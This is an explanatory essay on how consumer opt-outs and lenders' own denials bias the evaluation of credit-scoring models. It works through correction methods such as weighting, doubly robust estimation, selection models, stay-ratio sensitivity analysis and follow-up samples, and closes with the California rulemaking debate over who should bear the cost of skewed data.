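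The last mistake is common in medicine, where researchers sometimes assume that untested patients are healthy. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) gives the example of heart disease, for which doctors test women too rarely. A model trained on such records may recommend fewer tests for women.

To illustrate bias reversal with real records, Rambachan and Roth used searches from New York's stop-and-frisk programme between 2008 and 2013. They hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model and deleted some searches to simulate more or less biased police. As the simulated bias against Black people grew, fewer of them appeared in the half of people the model rated riskier, whereas more did when the model used either of the other two labels.

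Kallus and Zhou had earlier reached a seemingly contradictory finding, that a history of strict approvals can make a model harsher on the disadvantaged group. The harm in their case came from adjusting each group's threshold to equalise the measured error rates. Rambachan and Roth studied a model without this adjustment, trained on past decisions that drew on facts outside the file. Their result may fail if the model can't use group membership or infer it from other features, which matters for lenders that can't legally use race.

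A model that favours group B in this way isn't necessarily fair, and its predictions for that group are less accurate than if the officer had been unbiased. In the example, the lender would expect 5% of such borrowers in group B to default, but 15% would.

### When applicants select themselves

In all these cases, a decision by a lender, judge or police officer determined whose outcomes became known. Defendants generally can't opt out of a judge's decision, and Liu and colleagues describe people judged by automated systems as able only to respond, appeal or contest. A right to opt out gives applicants some control over who enters the data, which weakens the comparison with these cases in several ways.

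The direction of the error is harder to predict with opt-outs than with refused loans. A lender tries to refuse people who won't repay, so approved borrowers nearly always look better than applicants in general, as in Monedo's figures of 39% and 66%. People may opt out for various reasons, such as having a good explanation for a bad file, expecting the model to reject them, or hearing about the right from an agent over the phone. An analyst therefore can't assume that stayers' figures make the model look better than it is, or by how much. Bias reversal doesn't carry over to opt-outs either, because a retrained model can be too generous or too harsh to group B, depending on the stay ratio.

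A deeper problem is that applicants who opt out may know things that a score built from their file can't reflect, such as that a new job starts next month or that a marriage is ending. Monedo approved loans automatically, so its files contained most of what had decided who got one, which probably helped the corrections that worked. The closest parallel to opting out in the lending studies is a member of staff overriding the score for an unrecorded reason. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated such overrides with a feature hidden from the model. Bayesian evaluation became less accurate but still did much better than testing on approved applicants. In training, a selection model did better than their own method once staff overrode more than about a fifth of decisions. However, all the simulated overrides depended on the same hidden feature, whereas applicants opt out for many different reasons.

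Opt-outs usually leave some stayers with every kind of file, so correcting for them, unlike correcting for refusals, doesn't require extrapolating from strong files to weak ones. They also tend to remove fewer people than refusals do. In the British data, refusing the worst-ranked fifth of applicants inflated the AUC by only 0.007, and opt-outs remove just 9% of applicants in the running example. This is mildly reassuring about the overall figures, but not about group B, which loses a quarter of its members for reasons that may be unrelated to rank.

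Bayesian evaluation is also hard to apply in practice because it needs a score for everyone whose outcome is missing. A lender has usually scored the people it refused, but it is not allowed to score Californians who opted out if the strict reading of the state's rules is right. If the whole file of someone who opted out is gone, the lender has no record to fill in.

### Treating loan officers like judges

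The methods that rely on lenient and strict judges need decision-makers with different standards. A model with one threshold is like a court with a single judge, so a lender can use these methods on stayers only if it has varied the threshold between similar applicants. For people the model denied, randomly granted loans remain the least biased source of outcomes.

Leavers are different, because loan officers decide their cases. In the running example, 1,125 applicants opted out, and the lender had no way of knowing that 900 of them would repay. Suppose it assigns their cases at random to three officers, 375 each:

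| | Share of leavers approved | Share of those approved who repay |
|---|---|---|
| Officer 1 | 60% | 92% |
| Officer 2 | 70% | 89% |
| Officer 3 | 80% | 86% |

The repayment rate falls by 3 percentage points for each 10-point increase in the approval rate. Extending the line to an officer who approves everyone gives a repayment rate of 80%, and 80% of 1,125 is 900. The lender has estimated the missing number without approving any extra loans.

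With so few cases, the estimate is rough. Small chance differences between the officers change the line's slope, and the resulting error grows the further the lender extends the line. The 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the range is about 72% to 88%. The most lenient officer's cases alone, without assuming a straight line, would put the rate between about 69% and 89%, so the extrapolation adds little to these simpler bounds. New York's courts supplied hundreds of thousands of cases, and few lenders will have nearly as many for people who opt out.

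Differences in skill would also mislead the lender. If Officer 3 were better than the others at judging applicants, 90% of that officer's borrowers might repay instead of 86%. The fitted line would then reach 87% at full approval, and the lender would believe that about 980 leavers would repay. Loan terms could have the same effect if, for example, the officer who approves the most people also offers the smallest loans.

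Random assignment may be the hardest condition to meet. Many lenders send difficult cases to senior staff, and applicants may choose a branch or ask for an officer they know. An officer who seems strict may then just have weaker applicants. Giving each new case to the next available officer comes closer to random assignment, provided staff can't swap cases and the lender compares officers who work the same shifts. The lender can check how close it is by comparing the features that each officer's applicants had before any decision.

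Even if every condition holds, the result describes only the people who opted out under a particular notice. Rewriting the opt-out form may change who opts out, whereas reassigning judges doesn't change who a court's defendants are. To find out how the model would have treated people who opted out, the lender would also need shadow scores. Where the law allows these scores, the lender could apply contraction to the opted-out applicants whom its most lenient officer approved, removing those the model rates as riskiest and comparing the rest with a stricter officer's borrowers. Appeals work similarly if the lender assigns them to reviewers at random. The lender could then use differences between reviewers to learn how many of the people who appealed deserved approval, but not how many of those who didn't appeal deserved it.

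## Correcting the figures and collecting what is missing

Few lenders will have enough loan officers and cases to learn much from differences between officers, but they have other ways to correct their figures. Some methods only reanalyse existing records, so they have to assume something about the people who left. Others collect new data, which costs more but requires fewer assumptions. The main methods are listed here, roughly from the strongest assumption to the weakest:

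| Method | What must be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| Weighting | Opt-outs are missing at random, and the lender's estimate of each person's chance of staying is right |
| Doubly robust estimation | Opt-outs are missing at random, and at least one of two models is right |
| Selection model | Something affects who opts out but not who repays, and hidden factors follow a pattern that the model allows |
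| Sensitivity analysis | Hidden differences between stayers and leavers are within a stated limit |
| Follow-up sample | The lender can find out what it needs to know about a random sample of leavers |

### Weighting stayers by their chance of staying

Weighting is the same method that lenders use to reweight approved applicants in reject inference, except that stayers now stand in for leavers with similar files:

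weight = 1 / P(O = 0 | X, A)

corrected wrongful-denial rate = total weight of the good borrowers the model denied / total weight of all good borrowers who stayed

In the running example, 95% of group A and 75% of group B stay, so the weights are 1.05 and 1.33. The 760 wrongful denials in group A count as 800, and the 180 in group B count as 240. The corrected rate is 1,040/10,000, or 10.4%. The uncorrected rate was 10.3% and the true rate is 11.5%, so the weights barely helped. They restored group B to its full size but counted its leavers as if they were like its stayers.

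The lender also knows that most leavers applied by phone. It can therefore calculate a separate weight for each combination of group and channel:

| | Good borrowers who stayed | Wrongly denied | Chance of staying | Good borrowers after weighting | Wrongly denied after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, online | 7,128 | 684 | 99% | 7,200 | 691 |
| Group A, phone | 472 | 76 | 59% | 800 | 129 |
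| Group B, online | 792 | 30 | 99% | 800 | 30 |
| Group B, phone | 708 | 150 | 59% | 1,200 | 254 |

The corrected rate is 11.0%, and the gap between the groups rises from 2 points to 4, still below the true gap of 6.25. The remaining error comes from group B's phone applicants, among whom people with weaker files were more likely to leave. If the recorded features fully explain who left, adding them to the model that estimates the chance of staying would remove this error too.

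The example assumes the lender knows which of the stayers it denied would have repaid. With real records, it would also have to divide by each person's chance of getting a loan, which is impossible under a strict threshold because that chance is zero for everyone below it. Weighting for opt-outs alone still works for the model's approval rate, which doesn't depend on outcomes, and for its precision, which depends only on the outcomes of approved applicants.

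The same problem arises if some kinds of people never stay. Chang and Wiens point out that weighting becomes unstable even when a person's chance of appearing in the data is just close to zero. By their formula, the variance of an estimate can be about 25 times larger if some people have a 1% chance of appearing than if everyone has a 50% chance. They expect this to be common when people decide by strict rules, such as when doctors order a test only for patients with particular symptoms.

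A lender can check for this by calculating how many equally weighted people would give the same precision:

effective number = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

Suppose 100 stayers have a weight of 1.1 and two have a weight of 30. The effective sample size is about 15, so those two people largely determine the result. Many analysts cap large weights, for example at 10, which makes the estimate more stable but under-represents the people who rarely stay. It is often clearer to leave such people out of the corrected figure, say so, and give worst-case bounds for them separately.

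### Doubly robust estimation

Weighting relies entirely on the model of who stays. An alternative is to predict the missing outcomes from the features, which relies entirely on the model of repayment. Doubly robust estimation combines the two, so that the answer is right if either model is right. To estimate the repayment rate, the lender averages this quantity over all applicants:

m(X) + S × (Y − m(X)) / e(X)

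Here m(X) is the predicted chance of repaying, e(X) is the estimated chance of staying, and S is 1 for a stayer and 0 for a leaver. Everyone contributes their predicted chance of repaying, and stayers also contribute a correction for how wrong the prediction was. The correction gets more weight if similar people usually leave.

Suppose 100 applicants have identical files. Half of them opt out, and 40 of the 50 who stay repay. If the opt-outs are missing at random, the repayment rate for all 100 is also 80%.

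| Predicted chance of repaying | Estimated chance of staying | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (right) | 50% (right) | 80% |
| 90% (wrong) | 50% (right) | 80% |
| 80% (right) | 80% (wrong) | 80% |
| 90% (wrong) | 80% (wrong) | 84% |

In the second row, the model predicts that 45 of the 50 stayers will repay, which is five too many. Each stayer represents two applicants, so the method subtracts ten repayers from the 90 it first predicted for the whole group. In the third row, the prediction is right on average, so there is nothing to correct and the wrong weights don't affect the estimate. To estimate an error rate, the lender applies this method to the numerator and denominator separately, then divides.

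In practice, both models will be slightly wrong. Rambachan and colleagues show that the resulting error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so two modest errors produce a much smaller one. They also fit the models on one part of the data and apply the correction to another, so that fitting noise doesn't hide the models' errors. They tested a version of this approach on simulated data with 5,000 records and 500 features. Its error was 1.9% larger than if they had known both models exactly, compared with 18.4% larger for a simpler method without the correction or the split.

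Neither weighting nor doubly robust estimation works if opting out depends on the outcome. In the earlier example, 1,000 applicants had the same file and 10% would default. Those who would repay opted out more often, so 11.7% of those who stayed defaulted. Everyone has the same features and therefore the same weight, and a repayment model trained on those who stayed predicts a risk of 11.7%, so both methods give 11.7% however large the sample is.

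### Selection models and randomised notices

Selection models are designed for this case. Economists developed them in the 1970s, and James Heckman's version is the best known. Khan, Tamer and Yao (2025), in *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models*, adapt the approach to yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a defendant returns to court. For opt-outs, their two equations would be:

stay if a(X, Z) > U
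repay if b(X) > V

U and V stand for all the unobserved factors that affect each result, such as a new job the applicant hasn't mentioned. If U and V are related, people who stay despite features that usually make people leave are unusual in ways that also affect repayment. The model estimates this relationship and uses it to correct the predictions.

To do this reliably, the model needs Z, a variable that affects the chance of opting out but not repayment. Without Z, the correction depends on assuming a shape for the hidden factors' distribution, usually a bell curve. The estimator that Khan and colleagues propose doesn't require a bell curve. It estimates everyone's tendency to be selected, then compares people with similar tendencies, because selection has affected them to a similar degree. It still assumes that the hidden factors are unrelated to the recorded features, which may not hold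 for opt-outs, since people with a bankruptcy on file, for example, may have more to explain than others.

It is hard to find a convincing Z in old loan records, but a lender can create one by randomly varying the wording or prominence of its opt-out notice. Suppose it tests two notices on 20,000 similar applicants and sees the outcome for every stayer:

| | Less prominent notice | More prominent notice |
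|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Stayed | 9,500 | 7,500 |
| Repaid | 8,170 (86%) | 6,300 (84%) |

If the opt-outs were missing at random, the two repayment rates would be the same apart from chance. The 2-point difference has a margin of error of about 1.1 points, so it is good evidence that opting out is related to repayment.

In the experiment, the less prominent notice kept 2,000 more applicants than the more prominent one, and 1,870 more of its applicants repaid. So 93.5% of the people who left only because of the more prominent notice would have repaid. This calculation doesn't need a selection model, but it assumes that nobody would leave after the less prominent notice but stay after the more prominent one.

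The data still don't include the 500 people who opted out even with the less prominent notice. Depending on how many of them would have repaid, the repayment rate for all applicants is between 81.7% and 86.7%. Extending a straight line through the results for the two notices gives an estimate of 86.5%. A selection model also gives a single figure by assuming how the pattern continues.

Both notices must make the right as easy to find and use as the law requires, so the lender should compare an adequate notice with a more prominent one. The choice of notice must also not affect repayment or who completes the application. If the more prominent notice makes some people abandon the form, the lender has to count them and treat their outcomes as missing too.

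### Testing a range of stay ratios

If a lender can't randomise its notice, it can still work out how much hidden selection would change its conclusions. Dividing the stayers' odds of repaying by the stay ratio gives the true odds, so the lender can try a range of ratios. For the 1,000 applicants with an observed default risk of 11.7%, this gives:

| Assumed stay ratio | True default risk |
|---|---|
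| 0.80 | 9.5% |
| 1.00 | 11.7% |
| 1.25 | 14.2% |
| 1.34 | 15.0% |
| 2.95 | 28.0% |

If the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.25, as the lender believes, the true risk is between about 9.5% and 14.2%. The lender approves anyone with a risk of up to 15%, so it would approve these applicants at any risk in that range. The decision would change only if good borrowers were at least 1.34 times as likely to stay as bad ones. A report should include this tipping point so that readers can judge whether such a ratio is plausible.

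The low end of the range is more cautious than the high end. Of the 1,000 applicants, 95 stayed and defaulted, so the true risk can't be below 9.5% even if every leaver would repay. A ratio of 0.8 is therefore close to the lowest possible value. But if all 185 leavers would default, the risk would be 28%. By stopping at 1.25, the lender rules out most of the high values, and it needs to justify that choice.

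One way to choose a limit is to leave an important feature, such as missed payments, out of the file and estimate what the stay ratio would be without it. This estimate assumes that the complete file explains who leaves. The lender might then argue that no hidden fact is likely to matter more than missed payments. This is only a rough guide, since people may opt out because of something unusual that isn't in the file.

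### Bounds from an Australian lender

Rambachan and colleagues prefer to make assumptions about outcomes instead of choices. They assume that people without a recorded outcome default at most Γ times as often as people with the same features and a recorded outcome, and set a lower limit in the same way. For people with the same features, the default risk at a given Γ is:

risk for everyone = observed risk × (1 + share missing × (Γ − 1))

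A Γ of 1 means the outcomes are missing at random. They argue that this is easier to reason about than how hidden facts affected past decisions, especially if several people influenced those decisions. For example, a bank may understand its own loan offers well but not why applicants accept or decline them.

They applied the method to the personal loan applications from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia described earlier. One of their analyses compared applicants with below-median and above-median incomes. If outcomes were missing at random, a test model's mean squared error was 0.169 for the lower-income half and 0.136 for the other. The ranges for the two halves didn't overlap until Γ reached 1.69. So to believe that the model was equally accurate for both, one would have to believe that applicants without a loan might default at least 1.69 times as often as similar borrowers. (The errors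 themselves are strangely high, because only 2% of the loans defaulted within five months, and predicting that nobody would default gives an error of 0.02. The comparison between the halves is more useful than the levels.)

The AUC led to a different conclusion. It was 0.616 for the lower-income half and 0.603 for the higher-income half, and the ranges already overlapped at a Γ of 1.25. Both the measure and the assumption therefore affected whether the model appeared to treat the two halves differently.

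Rambachan and colleagues also built a cautious credit score that predicted the highest plausible risk with Γ set to 2. If the bank lent only to the safest third of applicants, switching from an ordinary score to the cautious one would change the decision for 10.1% of all applications. The two scores gave different weight to features such as recent missed payments and the applicant's type of job.

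A lender can't copy these settings unchanged for opt-outs. In this analysis, Rambachan and colleagues assumed that applicants without a loan were never safer than similar borrowers. That is reasonable when a bank is trying to refuse bad risks, but good borrowers may be the ones who opt out. In the example of 1,000 applicants, only 5 of the 185 leavers (2.7%) would default, which is 0.23 times the rate among stayers. If the lower limit on that ratio were 1, the range for overall risk would start at 11.7% and miss the true value of 10%.

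### Following up a random sample of leavers

All these methods try to make up for missing facts about leavers. It may be better to collect those facts for a few of them. Suppose the lender follows up a random 90 of the 900 leavers who would repay, and finds that the model would have wrongly denied 21 of them. The estimate for all good borrowers is:

(940 + 900 × 21/90) / 10,000 = 11.5%

The standard error, which is the typical error due to chance, is:

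9% × √(23.3% × 76.7% / 90) ≈ 0.4 percentage points

The rate among leavers is uncertain by 4.5 points, but leavers are only 9% of good borrowers, so this has little effect on the overall rate. The overall rate has a margin of error of about 0.8 points, which gives a range of 10.7% to 12.3%, compared with worst-case bounds of 9.4% to 18.4%.

The same sample would improve the fairness audit. If it includes 40 leavers from group A and 50 from group B, and the model would wrongly deny 6 and 15 of them respectively, the estimated gap is 6.25 points, with a margin of error of about 3.2 points. That margin is still wide, but the lender can now be fairly confident that group B is worse off, while the bounds of −5.5 to 24.5 points left open which group was. To measure the gap more precisely, the lender should take more of its sample from group B, where most of the uncertainty lies.

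A real follow-up would be harder. The lender doesn't know who would repay, so it would have to sample one in ten of all 1,125 leavers, or about 113 people, and then find out two facts about each.

First, the lender needs to know what the model would have decided. This requires a shadow score, which in California probably means obtaining consent when the person opts out. Second, the lender needs to know whether the person would repay, so it has to lend to everyone in the sample, including people the loan officers would refuse. If the officers would have approved 70% of the sample, and 89% of those people would repay, the lender has to make about 34 extra loans, of which about 14 would default. The loans should have the model's usual terms, because a smaller loan might be easier to repay.

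Some people will refuse to take part. If 30 of the 90 good borrowers refuse, and the model would wrongly deny 14 of the other 60, the overall rate could be anywhere from 10.8% to 13.8%, before allowing for chance. That range is still much narrower than the original bounds. Asking all 900 and hearing from only 90 volunteers would be far less useful, because the other 810 would still be missing and the bounds would be about 8 points apart. A lender should therefore choose a small sample and work hard to get an answer from everyone in it.

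A cheaper option is to look up whether the people who opted out repaid other lenders. Rambachan and colleagues show how to calculate bounds from such a substitute outcome, for example a default on a credit card. The method assumes that, among people with the same features, the substitute matches the true outcome equally often whether or not that outcome was recorded. The lender can check the match for its own borrowers but has to assume it for everyone else. It also needs a lawful reason to look at the credit files of people who opted out.

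### Lending to some people the model would deny

The lender can't learn from following up leavers whether the stayers its model denied would have repaid. The running example has 2,000 of these denied stayers, so the stayers' wrongful-denial rate could be anywhere from 0% to 19.7%. Suppose the lender approves a random 100 of them and 47 repay. It can then estimate that about 940 of the 2,000 denials were wrong, and that the rate is between about 8.4% and 12.2%. But the other 53 borrowers default, which costs the lender money and damages their credit records.

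Yang and colleagues propose *bounded exploration* to limit this harm. The lender sets a floor below its usual threshold and takes these steps:

1. Approve everyone above the threshold.
2. Approve people between the floor and the threshold with a fixed chance, such as 10%.
3. Deny everyone below the floor.
4. Update the estimates of how good and bad borrowers score. Use all the new borrowers from below the threshold, but only a random 10% of those from above it, so that high scorers don't dominate the data.
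5. Set a new threshold and floor, and reduce the chance of approval in step 2 as the estimates improve.

The lender sets the floor using a reference point in the estimated scores of people who would default. It places the floor so that, according to its current estimates, as many of these people score between the floor and the reference point as between the reference point and the threshold. For example, if the reference point is at the 60th percentile of these scores and the threshold is at the 80th, the floor is at the 40th. If the lender raises the reference point to the 70th percentile, the floor rises to the 60th, so the lender takes less risk but learns more slowly. After each round, it moves the reference point to the median score of the defaulters it observed between the floor and the threshold.

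Yang and colleagues prove that bounded exploration eventually corrects the estimates if the scores have a single peak and only one feature of their distribution, such as the average, is unknown. In simulations, approving people at random from the whole range below the threshold corrected the estimates faster and led to fewer mistakes in total. Bounded exploration did better when mistakes counted for more the further below the threshold the person had scored.

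The method was also tested on two real datasets. On FICO credit scores, it corrected the estimates for both racial groups. On the Adult income data, it reduced but did not remove the error for high earners in the non-White group, because there were only 1,080 of them. A group that has lost many members to opt-outs could have the same problem. The method doesn't ensure that each group gets a fair share of the extra approvals, so the lender should check this separately.

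Bounded exploration improves the model near its threshold, but it can't provide an error rate for everyone, because people below the floor never get loans. A small random sample from the whole range is more useful for an audit. Neither replaces a follow-up of leavers, who may differ from the people the model denied.

### How to choose

A lender should first check whether its decision would be the same at both ends of the worst-case bounds. If so, it doesn't need a correction. If not, it can use doubly robust estimation for its main figure, provided that some people of every kind have stayed in the data, and then test how strong hidden selection would have to be to change the decision. If only an implausible stay ratio would change it, the lender can stop there.

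If a plausible ratio would change the decision, the lender should collect new data, because more analysis of the same records is unlikely to help. Randomising the notice costs little and shows whether opting out is related to repayment. A follow-up sample costs more but can directly measure the model's errors on people who opted out. Repayment takes a year or more to observe, so the lender has to start either one well before it needs the results.

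Selection models are probably best used as a check on another method. They brought no noticeable benefit in the British lending data, and their results can change considerably with assumptions that are hard to verify. If a selection model and doubly robust estimation give very different answers, the lender should report both results.

### Who should bear the cost of skewed data

These methods cost money, and some require data that people have asked a company not to use. This raises the question of whether the law should limit the right to opt out to keep the data representative, or companies should pay to correct the damage.

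While California was writing its rules, the California Chamber of Commerce argued for limiting opt-outs. Its *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025) says that letting people opt out of training "undermines the development of fair, accurate, and safe ADMT" (automated decision-making technology). It cites advice from regulators and technical experts that training data should resemble the population a system will serve, and notes that the California Privacy Protection Agency itself had warned about the risks of skewed data.

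But the agency raised those risks to explain why companies should have to identify and reduce them, so the same warning can support either side. CalChamber's argument about skewed data also concerned only the draft's right to refuse training, which the final rules dropped. CalChamber objected to the right to refuse a decision on other grounds, mainly that the agency was exceeding its legal authority.

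Other opponents of the training opt-out made different arguments. The Center for Data Innovation's *Public Comment on CCPA regarding ADMT* (2025) argues that training a model on data internally doesn't necessarily harm anyone directly, and that California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, was turning a privacy law into regulation of AI. The technology trade group CCIA, in comments published by the CPPA, wanted the rules to exclude fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) because it is an internal operation. These arguments don't depend on who opts out, so evidence that opt-outs don't skew the data wouldn't answer them.

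Consumer groups wanted companies to do more checking. Consumer Reports (2025) supported the draft rules in February, arguing that automated decisions can be biased and faulty. In June, Consumer Reports (2025) asked the agency to restore a duty to assess whether profiling based on physical or biological traits works and whether it discriminates. The advocacy groups EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America (2025) also objected to companies processing personal data without adequately assessing and reducing the risks. These comments aren't about skew from opt-outs, but they fit the view that a company that chooses to automate decisions should pay to find out whether its system works.

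The legal scholar Aziz Huq opposes a right to a human decision for other reasons. *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) is mainly about government decisions, such as those on bail and welfare. Huq cites studies in which probation officers made risk predictions less accurate by overriding them. He also doubts that the people who appeal will be those the system got wrong, and thinks that wealth, knowledge or social class may predict who appeals. If a model lacks important information, he would improve its data for everyone, because correcting individual cases may delay a general solution.

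Huq's point about class gives a reason to expect that opt-outs might skew the data, although he doesn't argue this himself. In place of a right to a human decision, he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a system that doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets the usual standards of its industry. This would make the operator responsible for data quality. Someone could therefore agree with Huq that the right to a human decision is a mistake and still reject skewed data as an excuse for a poor model.

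The running example gives some support to making large companies pay, because a follow-up of about 113 people reduced a 9-point range to less than 2 points. Removing the right to opt out wouldn't have given the lender complete data, since its own denials hid more outcomes than the opt-outs did. The argument for limiting that right is stronger for a small company with too few opt-outs to sample, or for a group so small that a few opt-outs make its error rate impossible to estimate.

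Lawmakers could also reduce the conflict without removing the right to opt out. California already lets businesses offer an appeal in place of an advance refusal, which keeps everyone's score but forces people to accept the model's decision first. Lawmakers could instead let people refuse the decision but clearly permit the company to compute shadow scores for testing. That would make audits much easier but override the wishes of people who don't want the model to process their data at all. Asking each person for permission respects those wishes, and the bounds show how much accuracy the company loses when people say no.
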